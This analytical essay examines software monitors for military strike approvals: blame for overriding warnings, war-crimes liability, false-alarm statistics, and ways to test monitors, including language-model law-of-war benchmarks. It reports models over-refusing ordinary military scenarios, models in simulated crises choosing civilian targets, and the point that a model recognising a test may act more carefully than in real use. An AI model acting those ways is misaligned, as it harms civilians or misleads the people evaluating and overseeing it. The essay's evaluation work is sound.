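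One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had told workers to cut corners when they tested the valves.

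An officer who overrides a strike monitor has more control than those operators did. Blaming the officer is correct if the alert reads "hospital at aimpoint", the officer has ten minutes, and the strike isn't urgent. The officer is better described as a crumple zone when the alert reads "elevated risk" and disappears after four seconds.

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes three tests for whether someone really controls a decision made with a targeting system: whether they can explain its recommendation, have time to assess it, and are free to reject it. The same tests apply to a monitor's warnings. An officer who could not find out what triggered the warning, had no time to check it, or lacked the authority to postpone the strike should not bear the blame alone.

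The design of a system can change how people judge its user. In the experiment *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised drones with a support system that offered one to six actions. The number of actions strongly affected how responsible they considered the supervisor, but had no significant effect on their ratings of the developer.

### The clean check as an excuse

People can also use a machine to avoid blame. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a system partly to spare themselves guilt if things go wrong. An officer who approved a strike despite having doubts could later tell an inquiry that the system had found no breach of procedure.

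People involved in a strike can already blame one another for a mistake, and a monitor gives them something else to blame. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes an argument by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan that everyone involved in a deadly mistake can believe it was someone else's. The analyst thinks the commander wanted an unrealistically low casualty estimate, while the commander thinks the analyst's estimate was sound.

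Relying on the monitor is sometimes a good excuse. An officer who trusts a tested search of the no-strike list, and has no other sign of a hospital, has behaved as responsibly as a pilot who trusts a working altimeter. The excuse fails if the monitor never checked the point at issue. A clean no-strike search doesn't show whether the man in the car is a bomber, and a strike expected to kill 19 people isn't acceptable just because it passes a check with a limit of 20. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that commanders remain responsible for decisions to use force and must not substitute AI for conscience. That seems right for proportionality, where no program can supply the answer, but too strict if it means an officer may never rely on a machine for a fact.

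### Did AI or people cause the Minab strike?

The public argument about the school in Minab contains both kinds of blame-shifting. Albergotti (March 2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that critics had rushed to blame AI, while his sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images for target lists. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to overlook the school. Reviewers could have requested a computer comparison of old and new images in the last day or two before the strike, but it was unclear whether anyone did.

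Officials described the Pentagon's internal review in September. Erfan's article about it has a headline stating that the Pentagon "Blames AI", but also covers the old intelligence and the staff cuts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the same findings in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), whose headline attributes the strike to a series of American errors. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

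These accounts conflict less than they seem to in the headlines. People can cause a disaster by relying on software for something it doesn't do, even if the software works perfectly. Petraeus is probably right about the final decision, but that is little help in deciding who deserves blame. Whoever approved the target probably saw the site listed as military in a database that several earlier reviews had left unchanged. Blaming only that person would create a moral crumple zone, while blaming only the AI would excuse both the approver and the leaders who cut the staff and left the databases unconnected.

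The Stanford Daily's opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* better identifies the failure: whoever or whatever nominated the school as a target, the people who approved it didn't notice that the intelligence was stale. Even so, those people had very different amounts of power. A senior commander could have slowed the campaign down, unlike an analyst with 25 targets to clear before morning.

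Minab falls between two rows of the table because no check had been installed, but some staff may have thought there was one and taken the absence of a warning to mean that it had found no problem.

### What a logged warning would prove

Bo wrote in 2025 that no one had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting, so any account of how a court would treat a monitor's log is partly a prediction. That treatment would depend on the crime and the state of mind it requires.

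Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime. An officer who sincerely believes the clinic is a weapons store lacks that intent. A logged warning makes the belief harder to defend but does not disprove it, because the officer may have read the warning and thought it was wrong. The reason the officer gave for the override would matter more. A reason such as "drone shows rockets going in" supports a claim of honest mistake, unlike "strike anyway". If the officer never opened the alert, the log shows only that the monitor sent it.

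Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A warning would be most damaging under this standard because the prosecutor would have to prove only that the officer knew the building might well be a clinic, not that the officer believed it was one. A warning is strong evidence of such a risk if it is correct 31 per cent of the time, but weak evidence if it is correct 1 per cent of the time. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in a case about the siege of Sarajevo. Lawyers disagree about whether the ICC can do the same.

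That disagreement is part of a larger one about mistakes in war. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that the law already treats a soldier's honest mistake as an accident rather than a crime. He thinks having no one to punish for a machine's error is a special problem only if machines make more such errors than soldiers do. Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap in responsibility as inevitable, because calling something a "mistake" can hide failures of a whole system. She expects courts to rely more on what people knew and risked than on what they directly intended, and to give more weight to failures to act.

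A monitor strengthens her case in one respect, because its log can separate an unforeseeable accident from a risk that someone saw and accepted. She also points out that it may be unclear who launched an attack with an autonomous weapon. A monitor avoids this problem because the officer who overrides it has plainly ordered the attack. Failure to act would be an issue for other people, such as a duty officer who sees the warning and tells nobody.

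To be guilty of a disproportionate attack, the attacker must know that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A warning that 12 civilians are likely to die proves that the officer knew the number, but the court would still have to decide whether 12 was clearly excessive for that target. A pass from the monitor would help the defence in either kind of case, unless the officer had seen ambulances outside the building or knew that the monitor couldn't detect clinics missing from the list.

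### Commanders and states

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If a log shows that one unit overrode 40 warnings about hospitals in a month, its commander will struggle to deny having had reason to investigate. But the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the officers who overrode the warnings all made honest mistakes, the commander may not be liable under it, however carelessly he or she supervised them.

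Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to close such gaps by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would then answer for the systems under their control. Developers and the officials who buy the systems could also be liable, because they would count as commanders too. Scharf and Bazzy also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of what they knew.

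The idea of a digital subordinate fits a target-picking program such as Lavender better than it fits a monitor. A monitor that passes a bad strike has not attacked anyone, and the human who ordered the strike is already the subordinate. It is also hard to treat a developer as a commander, because a developer can't order a crew to hold fire or discipline it afterwards. Accessory liability is more promising, since it could apply to a commander who had seen tests in which the monitor missed half of all unlisted clinics but still told staff that a pass was enough.

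A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether the officer obeyed the monitor, overrode it or had none, and even if the officer disobeyed orders. Lawyers disagree about honest mistakes here too. Some say a state breaks the law whenever its forces direct an attack at civilians, while others say it does so only if the mistake was unreasonable. On the second view, the case could depend on the log, since an ignored warning is good evidence that the force didn't do everything feasible to verify the target. But the victims' government would first have to obtain the log, which the attacker will usually have classified.

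### Obeying every warning

If a logged warning can end a career, an officer may decide never to override one. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, sees this incentive in medicine: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

A simple calculation shows how such an incentive would distort an officer's decisions. Let p be the chance that a warning is correct. If overriding a correct warning would cause the officer 20 times as much trouble as obeying a false one, overriding makes personal sense only when:

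20 × p < 1 − p, so p < 1/21, or about 5 per cent

Suppose that, counting everyone affected, wrongly overriding a warning does only 4 times as much harm as wrongly obeying it. The officer should then cancel the strike only if the chance that the target is a clinic is above 20 per cent. If the officer checks fresh video after a warning and that chance falls from 31 to 10 per cent, the strike should go ahead, but an officer afraid of blame would cancel it.

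How people behave in practice is less clear. Doctors override about half or more of all drug alerts, even though an override can leave a record that a patient's lawyer could find. The Australian cadets who saw AI labels in a shooting exercise didn't automatically follow them either, but they had no reason to fear a trial.

The pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* comes closest to isolating the effect of keeping a record. Radiologists working without AI missed 2.7 per cent of the abnormalities in a set of chest X-rays. When the AI wrongly reported the same images as normal, they missed 33.0 per cent if its result stayed on file and 26.7 per cent if the researchers deleted it. The difference fits the theory that a record makes people defer, but it comes from only four cases and could be chance. About four-fifths of the increase occurred even without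 a record, so fear of leaving evidence can't explain most of it. The study also tested whether radiologists would accept a false pass, and people may respond differently to a false warning.

Obeying every warning about a listed hospital would do little harm when the target can wait. Obeying every warning is most dangerous when troops are under attack. A force can reduce this danger by showing officers how often each type of warning is correct, and by promising not to punish those who check a warning before overriding it and explain why, much as airlines protect pilots who make honest mistakes. It should also investigate strikes that officers cancelled because of false alarms, so that wrongly overriding a warning is not the only error that can hurt an officer's career.

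### Refusing the monitor

Commanders could avoid the evidence by refusing to install a monitor. This is a realistic worry, because some police departments dropped software that reviewed their officers' videos. After Minab, however, U.S. Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is only one command, and it was under intense public pressure, but its decision suggests that commanders won't always refuse.

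Refusing to install a monitor also becomes riskier for commanders as monitors improve. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and it is hard to call a check infeasible when a neighbouring command runs it on every target. A commander who refused a monitor after several warnings about bad data might find that decision harder to defend than one who installed a monitor that occasionally missed a problem.

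A more likely compromise is for a command to accept the monitor's warnings but refuse to keep a record of them. It could set the monitor to delete its alerts after a day, which would still help a crew avoid hitting a hospital but would leave investigators no alerts to review. The unit being monitored should therefore not control how long the log is kept. Central Command's new checks don't show whether it would accept that condition. It expanded them while the United States still had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the school.

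## How a monitor would be tested

To measure how well the functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab work, a tester needs a large set of strike files, some sound and some with an error, and has to know which is which. One anonymous remark is not enough evidence. The tester can easily identify errors that a search of the no-strike list should catch, but even experts disagree about whether a strike is proportionate.

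### Which errors have a right answer

Some violations are clear enough that any two testers would agree on them, and a tester can produce thousands of these by changing a date or a name. One example is an operator who last searched the no-strike list three days before an attack, when the orders require a search in the 24 hours before it. Others are an analyst whose certificate has expired and an officer who approved a strike without the authority to do so.

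Identification also has a right answer, but a tester can only use cases in which someone found out what the target really was. The test set will therefore contain many cases involving buildings and few involving men in cars. A wrong identification isn't always a breach of the rules, so the tester should mark such files "wrong target" rather than "rule broken" and score the monitor on the two separately.

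The best evidence on proportionality comes from an experiment in *Unreliable Protection* (2020), in which Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether people who know the principle apply it reliably. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts did not agree on a number, and neither did the officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

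The researchers did not test military lawyers as a separate group. Military lawyers have similar training and advise on real strikes, so they may agree more, but a tester would have to show that before using their answers as the standard. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, found that their judgements about targeted killings respond to the relevant facts. The experts and officers in the other experiment also responded well to the relevant facts, unlike the laypeople. So professionals seem to know which facts matter without agreeing on which strikes are acceptable. A follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

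If only 10 out of 20 officers call a strike excessive, a tester can't score a warning about it as correct or incorrect. The tester could keep only the cases on which at least 19 of the 20 agree, but those are the easy cases, and a good score on them would be little evidence of how well the monitor handles the rest.

The tester can also check for consistency, which doesn't require agreement on how many civilian deaths are acceptable. If a file predicts 12 civilian deaths and the tester changes only the name of the village, the monitor's answer should stay the same. If the monitor flags the strike at 12 deaths, it should still flag it when the tester raises the number to 30 for the same target. A monitor could pass both checks and still set the limit too high or too low. The choice of panel also matters, because a monitor tuned to the American officers' answers would pass some strikes that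 one tuned to the Israeli officers' answers would flag.

Because of this disagreement, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute thinks the law should focus on what a force does before it decides to attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards. Both leave records that a monitor can check, but a team can complete every step of a process and still do it badly, as the surgical time-outs showed.

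### Why most warnings may be false

Of 1,000 proposed targets, suppose that 10 have an error that should rule them out. A monitor finds 90 per cent of such errors, so it gives 9 correct warnings. How useful it is then depends on how often it flags the 990 sound targets:

| | Flags 5% of sound targets | Flags 0.5% of sound targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 9 | 9 |
| False warnings | about 50 | about 5 |
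| Share of warnings that are correct | 15% | 64% |
| Time to check them all, at ten minutes each | almost 10 hours | under 2½ hours |

The general formula is:

share correct = (e × d) ÷ (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of targets with an error, d is the share of those errors that the monitor detects, and f is the share of targets without an error that it flags.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would leave staff with about five false warnings for every correct one, which could cause alert fatigue. Reducing that rate to 0.5 per cent would help far more here than raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent, which would add only one correct warning for every nine.

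The share of warnings that are correct also falls when the force makes fewer errors. If only 1 target in 1,000 has an error, even the better monitor gives on average 0.9 correct warnings and 5 false ones per 1,000 targets, and the share is back to 15 per cent. A supplier's claim of "99 per cent accuracy" is little evidence that a monitor detects errors, because with 10 errors in 1,000 targets a program that never warned anyone would be right 99 per cent of the time.

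### Three hundred errors without a miss

A monitor that misses one error in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of catching all 20 bad files in a test (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A perfect score on a test that small would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor is reliable.

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, the tester needs enough errors that a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent would probably have missed at least one:

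0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

That means the monitor must catch about 300 errors without missing any. If it misses one, the tester needs about 475 errors in total to make the same claim.

At 10 errors per 1,000 targets, a force would have to propose 30,000 targets to produce 300 real errors, and someone would have to find all of them. Testers therefore have to create most of the errors themselves. They need 300 of each kind of error that the claim covers, because a test on expired certificates does not show whether the monitor would catch a school that the database lists as barracks. A claim about five kinds of error needs about 1,500 files.

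### When the operator and the monitor miss the same error

Suppose the operator misses 10 per cent of errors and so does the monitor. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

If the operator and the monitor each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, about 10 in 1,000 errors get past both. If they read the same faulty database, however, the monitor may miss exactly the errors that the operator missed, and up to 100 get through.

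In most real cases, the operator and the monitor will share some causes of error but not all. If the operator misses 10 errors in 100, and 6 of those 10 come from wrong records that the monitor also reads, about 6 per cent of errors will get past both, six times the rate predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates.

A realistic test puts the error into a copy of the database that both the analyst and the monitor use. At Minab the error was in the database. The correct information should be available only where it would be in practice, such as in a recent picture or an old note in another system. If the tester instead alters the coordinates in the analyst's file and leaves the database correct, the monitor will catch the error by comparing the two, but the test won't show whether it can catch an error in the database itself.

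### Replaying old strikes

Kunduz, Kabul and Minab are obvious test cases. The tester would release the data to the monitor minute by minute, as it reached the people involved, and record the time and subject of each warning. For Kunduz, the video and electronic messages would have to stop when the aircraft's electronics failed, because otherwise the monitor's task would be much easier than the one the headquarters at Bagram faced.

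Nearly all investigated strikes went wrong. A program that objected to every strike would score perfectly on them, so the tester has to include many more ordinary strikes. An outside tester would also have to guess at part of what the Kabul strike cell knew, because the report on that strike is classified.

Famous strikes are also flawed test cases because their outcomes are widely known. A developer can tune a program to catch the Kunduz hospital strike, and a language model has probably read about it in training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *WARBENCH* when they built a test from 136 real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places, checked whether models could continue a scenario from memory, and discarded any scenario that a model recalled. Their more rigorous check worked only on models with open weights, because it needs the model's internal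 probabilities. A tester could go further and change the facts, such as the hospital's shape and which side of the field it is on.

### Planting errors, as airports do

Airport screeners look at X-rays of thousands of harmless bags, so airports use software that occasionally inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener has to report it, and then the software reveals that it was a test. This shows how well people detect a threat they almost never see.

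A force could plant false target files among real ones in the same way. It would have to ensure that each planted file leaves the queue before anyone can assign a weapon to it. Otherwise, if the staff and the monitor both missed the error, a crew might attack a real school. Urgent strikes leave no time for this safeguard, so planted errors for those strikes belong in exercises.

Planting errors also changes the thing it measures. Suppose the tester adds 40 bad files to the 1,000 targets. The monitor with the lower false-alarm rate then gives about 45 correct warnings and 5 false ones, so 90 per cent are correct instead of 64. The higher share of correct warnings should keep staff alert, but 36 of the 50 warnings are about files the tester made up, and an officer in a hurry may decide that the next one is a drill too. Staff should therefore have to answer every warning before learning whether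 the error was real.

### Running silently beside the staff

A tester can also connect the monitor to live operations and hide its warnings from the strike cell. This lets the force learn, before anyone relies on the monitor, how many warnings it would produce in a normal week.

This works well for false alarms, since someone can examine each warning, but poorly for misses. In the example above, the better monitor passes about 986 targets, one of which has an error. An auditor who examined 100 of those targets at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding the error. If the staff had also passed that target, their approval would seem to confirm the monitor's result.

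Testing a silent monitor also raises a moral problem, because the tester can't just take notes and watch if the monitor detects that an aimpoint is on a hospital. Someone outside the cell has to see the gravest warnings immediately and have the authority to stop the strike. This safeguard is worth having even though it makes the trial slightly less rigorous.

### Trials of the whole team

A program that detects 90 per cent of errors prevents only 45 per cent of them if staff act on half its warnings. In the Australian experiment, correct labels made no clear difference to the cadets' decisions. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) says that reporting by July indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If so, a test that measured only whether someone had warned them would have recorded a success.

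In a good trial, testers randomly assign strike teams to work with or without the monitor, give both groups the same cases, and compare their final decisions. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in bad decisions from 20 to 10 per cent, they need about 200 decisions in each group. They need more if each team makes several decisions, because one weak team can then distort the result.

The test could usefully include teams who believe that a monitor is running when it is switched off. If they catch fewer errors than teams who know they have no monitor, the difference is the harm done by treating a lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong. Some staff may have made this mistake with Maven, and testing the software alone could not reveal it.

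Trials that put officers through an exercise are expensive, and the officers know that no one will die. They may therefore check less carefully than they would in a real operation, although being watched may also make them more careful.

### Checking again after something changes

A good test result can become invalid when the rules of engagement, the region or the software version changes. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate in snow was 30 per cent. Maven has changed a great deal since, but a monitor that a force has tested over desert would run a similar risk of performing worse in a northern winter.

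Even a change that looks purely technical can alter how a monitor behaves after it has passed its tests. Developers often compress a language model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on a small computer. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the share of its decisions that complied with the law of war fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. A supplier who compressed a monitor after testing, to make it run on a laptop, would be delivering a version that had not been tested.

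The force should keep some test files secret and run them again after every update. Between tests, it can count the monitor's warnings. If the monitor normally gives 14 warnings per 1,000 targets but gives only 2 for 1,000 targets one month, something has probably broken, such as the link to a database. Chance alone would produce a drop like that about once in 10,000 months.

### Tests of language models on the law of war

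A monitor that reads messages and applies written rules would probably use a language model, and researchers have begun to test such models on the law of war. Most of these tests use tasks that are easier than a monitor's job or different from it.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three answers. The top scorers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are now old, so the test is probably too easy to separate current models. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that it may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. This answer restates the rule, so a model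 can choose it without being able to judge whether 15 deaths are too many. Another question, about who should answer an inquiry into a general's financial disclosure form, is unrelated to lethal force.

Other researchers have tested whether models refuse to help with war crimes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado of the Luxembourg Tech School, in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. The paper calls these abilities encouraging but fragile. They are also far from what a monitor needs, because violations can occur without anyone asking for help to commit them, as in the attack on the hospital at Kunduz.

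A monitor can fail by refusing to read a file, because the officer may take a blank screen for a pass. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the military scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent. The leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. Johns and colleagues found that ordinary terms such as "engage" could trigger a refusal. A tester should count every refusal as a miss unless the monitor clearly reports that it has not checked the file.

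In the scenarios the models answered, they had to plan an operation. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where a scenario raised a legal constraint, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent, and the small models at 31 to 38.5 per cent. Most violations happened because the model never mentioned the relevant constraint. When models reasoned in writing first, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

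Contradictory reports impaired the models' decisions more than missing ones did. Claude's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40 per cent of it conflicted with other reports. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict, which is a serious weakness in a program that would be used to point out such conflicts.

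*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises in which three older models acted for countries. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its runs and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Drinkall acknowledges that the choice of actions may have encouraged such attacks, since half were strikes, including strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. The trend over time is more useful to a tester. Drinkall had assigned civilian tolls to the civilian and dual-use targets, and the average toll of those the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A monitor may likewise behave differently after ten hours of messages than after ten minutes, so a tester should run it for as long as a real shift.

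### A test in which models judged other plans

Li and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes much closer to a monitor's job. To test whether language models could mark the *WARBENCH* answers, they had five models judge 27 plans for compliance with the law of war and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Each model judged the plans once with a checklist written by specialists in military law and once using its own judgement.

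| Average of five models | With the checklist | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the experts | 88.9% | 71.1% |
| Lawful plans wrongly flagged | 6.2% | 20.0% |
| Unlawful plans missed | about 16% | about 37% |

The last row follows from the published percentages, which fit only if 13 of the plans were lawful and 14 were not.

The large improvement from the checklist suggests that a force should have lawyers break each rule into specific questions before giving it to a model, instead of asking the model whether a strike is lawful. The checklist also covered proportionality, by comparing expected advantage with expected harm in light of earlier cases. Officers and academics disagree widely, so another group of lawyers might have written a different checklist, and the models' answers would then have matched that group's views instead.

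The experiment tested too few plans to support a purchasing decision. With the checklist, Claude wrongly flagged none of the 13 lawful plans, but its true rate of false warnings could be as high as about 21 per cent. Half the plans were unlawful, a higher share than any force would report. About 94 per cent of the models' objections were correct in the experiment, but if the models caught errors and raised false warnings at the same rates among 1,000 targets with 10 errors, they would give about 8 correct warnings and 61 false ones, so only 12 per cent would be correct.

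Newer models would probably do better on all these tests. But a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which makes its results harder to trust.

### Whether the law requires a test

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

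Galliott and Scholz's missile, which turns away from a red cross, needs a weapons review because the veto is part of the weapon. A program at headquarters that logs approvals is not a weapon. Monitors that warn officers or hold a strike are harder to classify. They probably need a review if officers treat a pass as clearance, because the program then helps decide which buildings a crew will hit, though a lawyer could argue that they only restrain force and so need no review.

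Even so, a force would need to measure the monitor's miss rate, because the review determines only whether the law forbids a weapon. No law forbids a monitor that misses half of all hospitals, provided that nobody relies on it.

US policy leaves a similar gap. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* says the directive also requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies such a weapon. A monitor that checks people doesn't select or fire at targets, so the directive probably doesn't cover it unless it is built into a weapon.

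### Bills in Congress

Both chambers of Congress put rules on military AI into their versions of the 2027 defence bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called a "big change". The new text would include systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. That description fits a monitor that can warn or hold, but might not cover one that only keeps records for later training.

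The Senate version applies to autonomous weapons and to AI used in targeting. According to Just Security's survey of the bills, it would require a design review, another review before troops receive the system, tests in realistic conditions and a central file of failures. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, which would make later replays much easier. The two chambers negotiate a single text, usually for a vote in December or January, so any of these rules could still be dropped.

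Several senators had introduced their own bills earlier in the year. Adam Schiff's bill calls for the most thorough testing, with realistic numbers of civilians present and an assessment of how people and machines work together. Elissa Slotkin's would let the Secretary of Defense waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators.

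Slotkin's standard is sensible for a machine that replaces a person, but it would be a poor one for a monitor, which works alongside people. The more useful measure is how many errors both the operators and the monitor miss. If operators miss 10 per cent of errors, an independent monitor that misses 30 per cent would reduce the share missed to 3 per cent. A monitor that misses only 10 per cent might not reduce it if it relies on the same database as the operators, because it could miss the same errors.

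Just Security points out that the senators' bills give little guidance on what a successful test should show. None systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military deploys an AI system. A command could therefore test a monitor in realistic conditions, find that it misses a third of unlisted clinics, and still meet the testing requirement.

### Pass-or-fail tests for emblems

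The Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and it has no standard for measuring whether they do. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes that the Pentagon's operational test office add pass-or-fail tests, which an algorithm would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Commanders would also have to certify, before using a system in their region, that someone had validated it for the humanitarian organisations working there.

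The same images could test a monitor. A person would propose the strike, and the tester would see whether the program flags it. Emblems suit this test because the right answer is clear and the red cross looks much the same everywhere. The logos of aid organisations are harder to test with, because there are many of them and most are not protected emblems under the Geneva Conventions.

The proposed test needs a limit on false alarms, because without one a program that never recommends a strike would pass, and so would a monitor that objects to every strike. The rule also doesn't specify how many images to use. Three hundred without a miss would support a claim that the miss rate is under 1 per cent, but only for conditions like those in the pictures. If all 300 show clean roofs at noon, the result is weak evidence that the system would recognise an ambulance covered in dust. The article suggests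 that the International Committee of the Red Cross set up a group to develop common training data and standards, which would spare each army from collecting its own data.

### Who should run the tests

A supplier should test its own monitor while building it, but its results aren't enough to decide whether a force should rely on the monitor, because the supplier wants to win contracts. The supplier also chooses which failures to count, and could in good faith leave out those caused by outdated records because it considers the records the government's responsibility.

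The command that will use the monitor has reasons to want it to pass. A commander who has promised to strike 1,000 targets in a day may prefer a program that seldom interrupts. The command also supplied the records the monitor reads, so any bad data found in the test would reflect badly on its own staff.

The Pentagon's operational test office would be a better tester than the supplier or the command because it neither sells the monitor nor plans the strikes. It would need direct access to the command's files and should draw its sample at random, since a command that chose the files could leave out the messy ones. The supplier should not see the final test cases beforehand. An outside body such as the Red Cross could provide some of the test cases on emblems and hospitals without access to secrets.

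The test office should publish four numbers for each kind of error: how many bad files it used, how many of those the monitor missed, how many sound files it used, and how many of those the monitor wrongly flagged. An enemy could learn from a high miss rate for false emblems, so the office might have to keep a few of the figures secret. The operators need all the figures, and a list of the errors that the monitor doesn't look for.
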